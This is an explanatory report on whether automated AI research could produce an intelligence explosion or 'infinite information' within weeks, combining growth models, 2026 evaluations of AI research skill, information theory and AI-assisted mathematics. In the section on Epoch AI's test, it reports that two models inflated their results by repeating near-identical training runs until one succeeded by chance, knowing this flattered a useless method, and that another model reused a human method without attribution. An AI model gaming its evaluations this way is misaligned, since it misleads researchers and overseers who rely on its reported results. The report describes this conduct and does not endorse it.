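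In Ord's sketch, the explosion settles into fast exponential growth once the rounds of improvement cannot get any shorter, and finally levels off. Growth might level off because silicon chips or neural networks have reached their limits, or because some subjects lack training data. It might also stop well before any of those limits because of some weakness in the system that started it.

The gain possible within weeks depends heavily on that minimum doubling time. If no doubling can take less than a day, the machines would be about 32 times as capable at the end of the four-week schedule, and another 30 doublings, a billionfold gain, would take another month. If no doubling can take less than two weeks, the machines would be only four times as capable after four weeks. A year would still allow 26 doublings, a 67-million-fold gain, unless growth levels off first. So even if the minimum rules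 out an explosion within weeks, an enormous but finite one could still happen within a year or two.

### Whether research would speed itself up

The schedule so far assumes the halving. In the models based on Jones's equation, AI research on a fixed stock of chips speeds itself up only if λ is larger than β. λ describes how much a larger workforce speeds up progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed if λ = 1, but makes it only about 1.4 times as fast if λ = 0.5. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. For a workforce of fixed size, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency divides the growth rate by 2^β.

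Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but the historical record gives their ratio. If efficiency has grown steadily while research effort has also grown steadily, the extra effort must have just made up for the extra difficulty. It follows that

λ/β = (doublings of efficiency per year) / (doublings of research effort per year)

A ratio above 1 means that research would speed itself up. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Dividing the efficiency estimates by these figures gives the following ratios:

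| Growth in efficiency | Effort grows 2× a year | Effort grows 3× a year | Effort grows 3.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10× a year | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this kind of comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so automated research would accelerate. In that case, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones "within months", even without more computing power. The table shows how much this conclusion depends on the figures chosen. With efficiency tripling each year, the result changes with the growth of the workforce and with whether chips count as part of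 research effort.

The ratio determines whether research accelerates, but the rate of acceleration depends on the difference, λ − β, because each doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the last. In this model λ is at most 1 and β is above 0, so the difference is less than 1 and each doubling takes more than half as long as the one before. The four-week schedule is therefore more favourable than the model allows.

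The time to reach infinity can differ greatly between two cases with the same ratio of λ to β, here 1.5. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, reaching infinity takes 5.3 times as long as the first doubling, so a four-week explosion needs a first doubling of about five days. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, it takes 15 times as long, so the first doubling must take less than two days. Those first doublings are between 20 and 120 times faster than present ones. A low λ means that extra researchers working in parallel add little, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that such limits could postpone a singularity even after AI has automated the research.

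Most published estimates are much longer than weeks. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed there was about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models the rest of the economy, with research in one sector making research in others more productive and higher output funding more research. Its simulation reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

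According to Thorstad, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it highly likely that the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence would take either minutes to days or months to years. But in the growth model that Thorstad takes from Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and reaches infinity after 18 months. AI researchers were more doubtful of a fast rise. In a 2016 survey of authors at two machine learning conferences, the median estimate was a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI.

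All of these timings assume that AI has taken over most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. They calculated that progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. That is below the threshold, but they say the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. Crossing it would start an acceleration but wouldn't mean that the acceleration would run its course in four weeks.

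### Whether ideas get harder too quickly

Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have badly underestimated diminishing returns. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each catch takes longer than the last. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Rich countries raised agricultural research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15%. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't solve this, he says, because the problems are harder no matter who works on them. Even a small loss of productivity would become very large when compounded over many cycles of self-improvement.

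His most relevant example is Moore's Law. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up the pace only by using far more labour and capital.

However, this example is much less damaging than it sounds. At one doubling every two years, chips went through about 21 doublings in that time, so they improved roughly three-million-fold while the research needed to keep up the pace rose eighteenfold. Each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. The difficulty does compound, as Thorstad says, but the researchers in Yudkowsky's series double in speed each time, which far outweighs 14% more work. With this difficulty added, the series reaches infinity in about 4.7 years instead of four.

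The need for capital is a stronger objection than falling productivity. Part of the extra effort went into laboratories and factories, and researchers who think faster do not speed up the physical work of building them. Some fields, such as drug research, also have much worse returns than chips. Past growth in algorithmic efficiency suggests that AI software is closer to chips than to drugs, but the ratios in the table above are too uncertain to show that λ is larger than β.

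The computer scientist Edward Felten has made a related argument from chess. For decades the ratings of the best chess programs rose in roughly a straight line, while the computers running them became exponentially faster. If intelligence in general responds to computing power in this way, each doubling of speed adds only a fixed number of points.

One reply is that chess ratings are logarithmic in the odds of winning, and nobody knows whether research skill corresponds to the rating, the odds or neither. If the rating is the right scale, the speed of research rises only in proportion to it, and computing speed x grows at a rate proportional to x log x. Growth is then double exponential, as in Kurzweil's network, and x stays finite at every date. It also starts slowly. If the first doubling takes two weeks, only three doublings finish within four weeks.

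### The competition for chips

An AI researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and that takes chips as well as thought. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing power for final training runs, and the other 90% for experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released product. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers would be waiting for a turn to use them.

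How much this would slow an explosion depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. If the two contribute equally, research effort is the square root of their product. Doubling efficiency on the same chips then doubles the thinking but multiplies effort by only 1.4, so research speeds itself up only if λ/β is above 2 instead of 1. On the estimates above, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would just about meet this condition, and a threefold gain would fall far short. If thinking can't replace experiments at all, extra thinking stops helping once the chips are always busy.

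One reply is that more efficient training also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments of the same size. But some improvements seem to show their full value only in large, expensive runs, so small experiments may miss them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and only 1.5-fold at small ones. Another reply is that AI could choose its experiments better and so learn more from each one. There is now evidence for this, discussed below.

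A company could also buy more chips. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough, partly because higher output pays for more research. But turning output into more research requires selling products, raising money and building factories and data centres, so it can't help much within a few weeks.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can swap researchers for chips, using changes in the relative price of the two. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill say that the whole debate relies on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence. The dispute matters less for the claim about weeks than for the general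 question of an explosion, because even the optimists, who argue that chips are no great obstacle, conclude that an explosion would take months or years.

Another kind of bottleneck could make an explosion start and then stall. AI might be very good at improving one part of the software and poor at improving another, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause "growth spurts". Suppose training a model has two steps, each accounting for half of the total cost. If AI removes almost all of the cost of one step and leaves the other unchanged, total efficiency nearly doubles and then stops improving. Someone measuring progress during the spurt could easily mistake it for the start of a much larger increase.

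### How well AI does AI research

The four weeks in the claim begin when AI can do AI research about as well as skilled humans. Tests from 2026 suggest AI has reached this level in some parts of the work but not others.

AI's best result so far is in choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested "experimental research taste", the ability to design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It used eight new tasks, on subjects such as selecting pretraining data and making models resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, the same one for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100, a data-centre chip, for up to 40 hours, within an overall limit of 120 hours. The comparison group was 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google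 DeepMind and Oxford. At least two tried each task, and the best attempt counted.

The best human attempt took 2.3 times as much computing time as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123, including their pay. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that this advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

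This is direct evidence that AI can ease the shortage of chips for experiments. Using the framework of Cunningham and colleagues, Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that better taste makes computing power for experiments about 15% more productive for each point on the capabilities index. In a fully automated company, that gain would make progress self-sustaining over most of the plausible range for the other numbers. But if a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

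They also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a well-known forecasting model. This raised the chance, from 51% to 88%, that better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. It also moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

Other results from the same study are less dramatic. Scores based only on the quality of the models' final answers, not on how quickly they reached them, doubled every 14.6 months without accelerating. The tasks were also small and easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the two models they tested did roughly half as well, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. An AI labeller checked 540 of the models' final submissions for originality and found no component that was new to the literature.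 None turned up in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. But the human experts invented nothing either, so this may reflect the tasks more than the models.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another test, in which Epoch AI had models try to invent a new training technique. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and neither had seen the paper on the human method.

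Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but its technique made training much slower. At similar training times it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods available to it. Fable 5 did not improve performance. Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one did well by chance. Both acknowledged in their records that this would make a useless method look better.

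Epoch then tried newer models, which had probably seen the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by adapting part of that method without attribution, but no model matched the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks, though they also say that progress has been exceptionally fast. The test covered only one invention, and a model might do better on another.

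AI has also struggled with research questions whose answers have no simple score. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original human authors rejected both results. Two case studies can't establish how often agents fail. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most benchmarks test narrow tasks with easily verified results, while AI research often goes beyond such tasks.

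The newest evidence, from November 2026, is consistent with this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

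An earlier METR evaluation shows how hard it is to measure the length of task an AI model can handle. One estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World, a trade magazine. METR did not consider the number robust, but it still concluded that the model did not make fully automated AI research possible.

AI has overtaken experts at some well-defined parts of AI research but still falls short on whole projects, especially those that need a new idea or have no clear measure of success. By this report's definition, human-level AI has not arrived. AI's uneven skills also make it hard to say when the claimed period of weeks would begin. When the last missing skill reaches human level, the others may be far above it, and research may then speed up quickly. But by then AI will already have made many of the easier improvements.

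The trends are fast, but not on the scale of weeks. The efficiency of the models' experiments doubles every three months, which is more than six times as long as the first step of the four-week schedule allows. Even on these small problems, a single attempt could take five days, so only five such attempts would fit one after another into four weeks. Training a leading model takes far longer.

### Why a much slower cycle would still matter

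The danger does not depend on this timetable, or even on acceleration. Ord considers a case in which AI makes its own development ten times faster but the growth curve otherwise keeps its present shape. Four weeks would then produce roughly nine months of progress at the old pace, which is far from infinite, and a year would produce a decade of progress.

Ord thinks this alone could be dangerously fast. AI systems would gain abilities faster than safety researchers could study them or companies and governments could decide what to do. Each new model would be a larger jump from the last, so society would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would have a much bigger advantage than it would today. He suggests governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining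 and the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

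## What counts as new information

Faster machines produce more output in a week, but the claim holds only if that output also contains more information. Whether it does depends on what "information" means. Mathematicians have two precise definitions, and neither matches the ordinary idea of finding something out.

The older definition comes from Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory in 1948. Shannon information measures, in bits, how much uncertainty a message removes. A message that had probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits. A fair coin toss carries 1 bit, a roll of an eight-sided die carries 3, and a message that the receiver was certain to get carries none. A source's entropy is the average number of bits its messages carry. Shannon was concerned with communication lines, which have to work for any message, and he called meaning "irrelevant to the engineering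 problem" (quoted by Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*).

The algorithmic information, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a single string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. It is usually written K(x) for a string x. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give examples of strings that contain very little, such as ten thousand 1s in a row, which a short loop prints, and the first million digits of π, which a short program computes. Most strings have no such shortcut. Among strings of any given length, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount. No program can compute K(x) for every string, but the size of a compressed file gives a rough upper estimate.

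Entropy and algorithmic information can differ widely. Suppose a source can send only two messages, each a novel. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, yet each novel may contain millions of bits of algorithmic information.

Knowledge is information that is true or useful and was not already available to those who receive it. Neither measure accounts for any of this, so a table of invented measurements can contain as many bits as a table of real ones.

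### Random bits and the library of all books

A device that turns electrical noise into a billion random bits per second would produce about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits in four weeks, all of them new Shannon information. The output would also contain about as much algorithmic information, because almost certainly no much shorter program could reproduce it. But nobody would learn anything from it. If "infinite information" only means an output of bits that grows without limit, a random number generator that never stops could produce it without any AI.

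Charles Bennett, a physicist and computer scientist at IBM, regards algorithmic information as a measure of randomness. In *Complexity in the Universe* (1994), he points out that organised objects such as genomes contain less of it than random strings of the same length, because a genome has to produce a living organism and most sequences would not.

Producing more can also reduce the total information. Hutter gives the example of a library that contains every possible book, which has no information content. A program of a few lines can print every possible book of a million characters in order. The output includes every true book of that length, along with versions of it that have errors and books that contradict it. To find a particular book, a reader needs its position in the sequence, and for a typical book that number is about as long as the book itself, because all of the information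 is in the choice of book.

Describing a random half of the library of all possible books would take an astronomically long list, because the list has to record whether each book is included. The complete library can be described in a few lines. So the "all possible books" that the joke proof predicted at the singularity would contain almost no information.

The value of a machine's output is also hard to judge from outside. Hutter notes that information compressed as far as possible looks exactly like random noise, so people watching a very advanced machine society might see only noise.

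### What a closed system can add

A closed system receives no data from outside after it starts. If it is also deterministic, so that each state fixes the next, there is a strict limit on how much algorithmic information it can add. Aaronson, in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, explains why. To reproduce the system's state after t steps, one needs only its starting state, its rules and the number t. So

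K(state after t steps) ≤ K(starting state and rules) + log₂ t + a small overhead

The log₂ t term is the number of bits it takes to write down t. The overhead covers a fixed instruction to run the system for t steps, and a few bits to mark where the number ends. The same description reproduces everything the system has printed by step t, so the limit applies to its whole output.

Suppose that 10¹³ bits, or 1.25 terabytes, describe an AI system completely, including its software, its stored data and the computer it runs on. Let it run for 10⁴⁰ steps. At a billion billion steps per second, this would take more than 300 trillion years. Since log₂(10⁴⁰) is about 133, the system's output at the end contains at most about 133 bits more than the 10¹³ it started with, plus the overhead. That is less than the information in 17 typed characters. (The true gain at exactly 10⁴⁰ steps is smaller still,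 because "10⁴⁰" is itself a short description of a long number.)

Each extra bit requires doubling the total number of steps, so even an explosive increase in speed adds very little information. In Yudkowsky's series, every round contains the same number of steps, because the machines run twice as fast as in the previous round for half as long. A million rounds would allow only about 20 bits more than one round.

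By Shannon's measure, the system adds no information. A deterministic program with a known starting state can produce only one output, so seeing that output removes no uncertainty for anyone who could have worked it out.

An endless output from a closed deterministic program has no more algorithmic information than the program itself. For example, Grünwald and Vitányi note that the infinite expansion of π contains only a few bits, because one short program prints its digits without end. If physics allows a machine that can complete infinitely many steps and go back to correct its earlier answers, the argument fails for that machine, because it could write down sequences that no ordinary program can print.

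A closed system may seem to gain more information when someone looks at only part of it. *Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Persistent Patterns and Colliding Particles* (2018) examines the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. The information in the whole grid can change by no more than about log₂ t, but through a small window, patterns appear, move and collide, and the information seems to grow. Similarly, a single book in the library can contain far more information than the complete collection. The extra information specifies where to look. If the machine selects which part to show, its program already contains the selection rule, so the limit still applies.

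Random events and outside data are the two ways around the limit. Each coin toss can add up to one bit, so randomness can add bits as fast as anyone can toss coins. Outside data can add bits just as quickly, and those bits may describe something real.

### Information about something

A random number generator adds no useful information because its bits aren't about anything. Information theorists use mutual information to measure how much one thing reveals about another. In Shannon's version, this is the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

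The data processing inequality states that processing data cannot increase what the data reveal about their source. If W is the thing of interest, X is the data collected about it, and Y is anything computed from X, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I stands for mutual information. Suppose a blurred photograph of a car is consistent with four equally likely number plates. Software may sharpen the picture and help a person narrow the answer to those four. But no amount of processing can show which of the four is right, and someone would need another photograph or a look at the car.

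The computer scientist Leonid Levin proved a version of this for individual strings in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984). He defines the mutual information of x and y as K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), the number of bits saved by describing them together. Processing x can raise this by at most a constant that depends on the procedure, whether the processing is deterministic, random or a mixture. Levin compares this to torturing an uninformed witness, which cannot give information about the crime.

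*Algorithmic Statistics* quantifies how much information a computation can add. A deterministic program can add at most its own algorithmic information, because the answer might be written into the program. A random process can gain d bits by luck, but only with a probability of about 2⁻ᵈ or less, which is roughly one in a million for 20 bits and one in 10³⁰ for 100 bits. So a closed AI system cannot work out facts about the outside world that its starting data left open, however fast it runs. It could still discover a great deal in those data that nobody had noticed.

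Mathematicians learn new things without observing anything, but all the theorems that follow from a set of axioms together contain little more algorithmic information than the axioms. This is because a short program can generate them. *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity* (Chaitin, 1974) describes such a program, which goes through all possible proofs in order of length, checks each one mechanically, and prints the theorem whenever a proof is valid.

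Gregory Chaitin used this program to prove a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If the axioms contain n bits, no proof from them can show that a particular string has complexity greater than n + c, where c is a fixed number. To see why, suppose there were proofs that particular strings have complexity above some number m much larger than n. A short program could then search through all proofs and print the first such string it found. The program would need only the n bits of axioms, about log₂ m bits to specify m, and a fixed search routine. If m is large enough, this comes to fewer than m bits, which contradicts the proof that no program that short can print the string.

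A machine can easily produce very complex strings by tossing coins, because nearly all long strings produced this way are complex. But by Chaitin's theorem, it cannot prove that any particular string is much more complex than its own axioms. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit in practice at often no more than a few thousand bits. The theorem doesn't limit how many other theorems a machine can prove.

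### The cost of getting an answer

Under these limits, even the hardest proof adds almost no new information once someone has written down the axioms. The same is true of the prime factors of a 2,000-digit number. The number has only one set of prime factors, so finding them removes no uncertainty in Shannon's sense, and a short program can compute them from the number, though it might take longer than the age of the universe.

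The best reply to the limit on closed systems is that both measures describe what an observer with unlimited computing power could work out, and no such observer exists. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned little or nothing by either measure, even though it became superhuman at chess by playing against itself from the rules alone.

Chaitin had already seen that computing something can replace being told it, and vice versa. Someone who wants to tell a colleague which strings have complexity below n can send the complete list, or send n bits of axioms from which the colleague can deduce it. The length of the list and the time needed to deduce it both grow faster than any computable function of n.

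Even modest searches are infeasible without some insight. A blind search for a 1,000-bit proof may have to check 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, candidates, and the system that runs for 10⁴⁰ steps would cover almost none of them. If it finds the proof by a cleverer method, it has produced knowledge that was not available to anyone before, even though the proof adds almost no algorithmic information.

Time saved is therefore a possible measure of what a machine has learned. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) develop this idea for tasks where a computer can check every proposed answer. They start from Levin and Solomonoff's result that one general search method can solve any such task in at most 2ˡ times as long as the best specialised method, where l is the length in bits of that method's program. This factor is usually enormous, but experience can reduce it by showing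 which methods to try early. Achille and Soatto find that the largest possible speed-up is 2ᴵ, where I is the algorithmic mutual information between the past data and the solution, so 30 shared bits could make a search about a billion times faster.

They also prove that if the tasks and the data come from a process with K bits of algorithmic information, experience can speed up the search by a factor of at most 2ᴷ. For a closed system of 10¹³ bits that creates its own tasks and training data, K is at most about 10¹³. That rules out an infinite speed-up, but in practice the limit of 133 new bits hardly restricts how much faster the system can find answers.

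Bennett proposed logical depth as another way to count the work behind an object. An object is deep if every plausible way to produce it takes a long computation. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) states that a string is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than time d is compressible by at least s bits. The compression condition is needed because a program that contains the whole string and prints it is always fast. For a deep string, this program is needlessly long, so it counts as an implausible coincidence under the definition.

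Random strings are shallow, because they have no program much shorter than the one that simply prints them. A long row of zeros is also shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. Bennett suggests that the second million digits of π may be deep. They look random, but a short program can produce them by computing π and discarding the first million digits. Nobody had proved that no short program could produce them quickly.

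Under what Bennett calls a slow growth law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. In Bennett's example, someone adds one bacterium to a flask of sterile nutrients. The flask soon fills with bacteria, but almost all of the depth was already in the first one, which took billions of years to evolve. Copying an AI system's results a billion times would likewise add almost no depth.

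The slow growth law does not prevent an intelligence explosion, because "slow" refers to computation steps, not days. A machine that runs a thousand times faster can build up depth a thousand times faster. The example system could gain only about 133 bits of algorithmic information in 10⁴⁰ steps, but its output could be up to roughly 10⁴⁰ steps deep.

Depth is still a poor measure of knowledge, because it counts how much work an object must have taken even if that work was pointless. Aaronson also doubts that depth captures what makes things interesting. Milk half mixed into coffee forms tendrils whose outlines take many bits to describe, but a program given those outlines can draw the picture quickly, so the half-mixed cup need not be deep.

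### Structure that a limited observer can learn

Aaronson preferred to measure the part of an object's description that captures its pattern and leave out the noise. He found that this quantity, called sophistication, also grows by no more than about log₂ t in a closed system if the observer has unlimited computing power. He suggested limiting the observer to fast programs.

Finzi and colleagues have turned a similar idea into a measure that they can estimate in experiments. They consider an observer who can only run programs that finish within a time limit T. Each program P is a model that assigns probabilities to possible data X. The best model is the one that minimises

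|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X))

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The first term, for the best model, is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that the observer can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which is whatever still looks random to that observer.

Computing can increase both quantities. A secure pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a long sequence that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe such generators exist but have not proved it. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a billion, the output's Shannon entropy is still only 256 bits. But to an observer with limited computing power, it contains nearly a billion bits of randomness and almost no structure to learn.

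Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to study when computing also creates structure. These are rows of black or white cells in which each cell's colour at the next step depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly, and there was little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because the results looked completely random. With rule 54, they kept improving throughout training and learned a great deal of structure.

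The three programs were almost identical and used the same amount of computing. One produced something trivial, another noise, and the third something worth studying. This is direct evidence against a simple link between more processing and more knowledge, though it also shows that processing alone can produce something for a limited observer to learn. Finzi and colleagues estimated that structure also made up only a tiny part of the information in real data, including web text, chess games and small images. In the images, more than 99% was random.

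The amount of structure a model finds also depends on its computing power. In another experiment with rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly learned more structure as their computing power increased. Above a certain level, working through the steps one by one became the better method, and the measured structure suddenly dropped. A model with that much computing power could apply the simple rule repeatedly, so it no longer needed to recognise patterns and how they collide. Finzi and colleagues think this case is unusual and expect more computing power to reveal more structure in most natural data.

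The literal claim of infinite information has a problem. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out everything a closed system will ever produce from its starting state, so the system could never give that observer new information. Achille and Soatto similarly conclude that a system with unlimited resources has no need to learn, because it can solve every checkable task by brute force. If machines became infinitely fast, their reasoning would produce new information only for slower observers.

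### Which kinds could be infinite

The table separates growth that never stops from an infinite total reached within weeks. Every row except the first applies to a closed, deterministic machine that runs ordinary programs.

| What is counted | Growth without any ceiling | Infinite total within weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Random bits, from a random source | Trivial | Needs an infinite output rate |
| True statements of any kind | Trivial | Needs an infinite output rate |
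| Algorithmic information | Possible, at one bit per doubling of the steps | Impossible |
| Information about the outside world | Impossible | Impossible |
| Logical depth | Possible if memory can grow | Needs infinitely many steps |
| Structure for a limited observer | Open | Open, and needs an infinitely long output |

Generating true statements is trivial because a machine can print "1 + 1 = 2", "1 + 2 = 3" and so on forever. Writing about intelligence, Hutter remarks that automated theorem provers can already generate one true statement after another, and that doing so without any priorities is "not too intelligent".

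The last row matters most for the claim, and the mathematics behind it is incomplete. Finzi and colleagues prove that the structure in a string of n bits can grow at least in proportion to log n, which increases without limit but very slowly. Their proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They suspect, but haven't proved, that there is no fixed limit on how far the structure in a program's output can exceed the program's length. The structure can never exceed the output's length by more than a fixed amount, so a finite output always contains a finite amount of structure.

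Even a definite answer would not show how much of the structure was useful, because epiplexity counts every pattern an observer can learn, whether or not it helps with anything else.

Knowledge also needs a recipient. Hutter imagines fast machines giving people information as quickly as people can absorb it, and notes that a human brain has bounded capacity even when connected directly to a computer. A person who read 250 words a minute for four weeks without sleeping would read about ten million words. People therefore cannot acquire infinite knowledge within weeks, so only the machines could receive it.

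## New knowledge from thinking alone

Mathematicians make no measurements, so mathematics is the best place to look for knowledge that comes from thinking alone. It will also never run out of hard theorems, however fast machines become. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof of it exists. If a computable formula gave the greatest proof length that a theorem of a given length could need, a program could settle any statement by trying every proof up to that length, which would contradict Church and Turing's result. So no such formula exists, and some short theorems must need extraordinarily long proofs.

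Mathematics also has a way to tell a real result from a false one without asking anybody. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs.

### The Riemann hypothesis

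On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a smooth estimate. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

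The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop Lean and its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted it. Two of the checkers have been proved incapable of accepting a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

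According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof took less than six weeks, from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. So AI can help to produce major new knowledge within weeks and without new measurements. But Claude and Alpöge started from OpenAI's result and the published literature, not from bare axioms. Alpöge chose the approach, though he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

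Mathematicians learned very little from the answer alone, because they had expected it for decades. Someone who was 99% sure the hypothesis was true gained about 0.015 bits from learning that it was. The proof is the valuable part, but its length is a poor measure of how much knowledge it contains. Five days after the original proof, on 25 November, Luke Sernau posted a proof of the same theorems, written with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) checked both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and found no errors.

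People have also been slower to understand the proof than to accept it. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November draft of the guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

A proof checker doesn't check that the theorem is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of this statement, but a mistake in the other direction could turn a hard theorem into an easy one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code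 didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. This was not a problem for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted its statement in Lean's library.

### A search that gained three ranks

AI has made much less progress on finding elliptic curves of high rank, another problem in number theory, although the answers are even easier to check. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. In 2006 the mathematician Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28, and in 2024 he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29.

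People began using AI in the search in 2026. In August, Claude, working with Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell, found curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* had posed rank 30 as a challenge, in the hope that an AI would need a useful new idea to meet it. However, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, all the record curves came from a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. By mid-November, people using AI had searched roughly 10¹⁹ curves and found three of rank at least 32, the current record.

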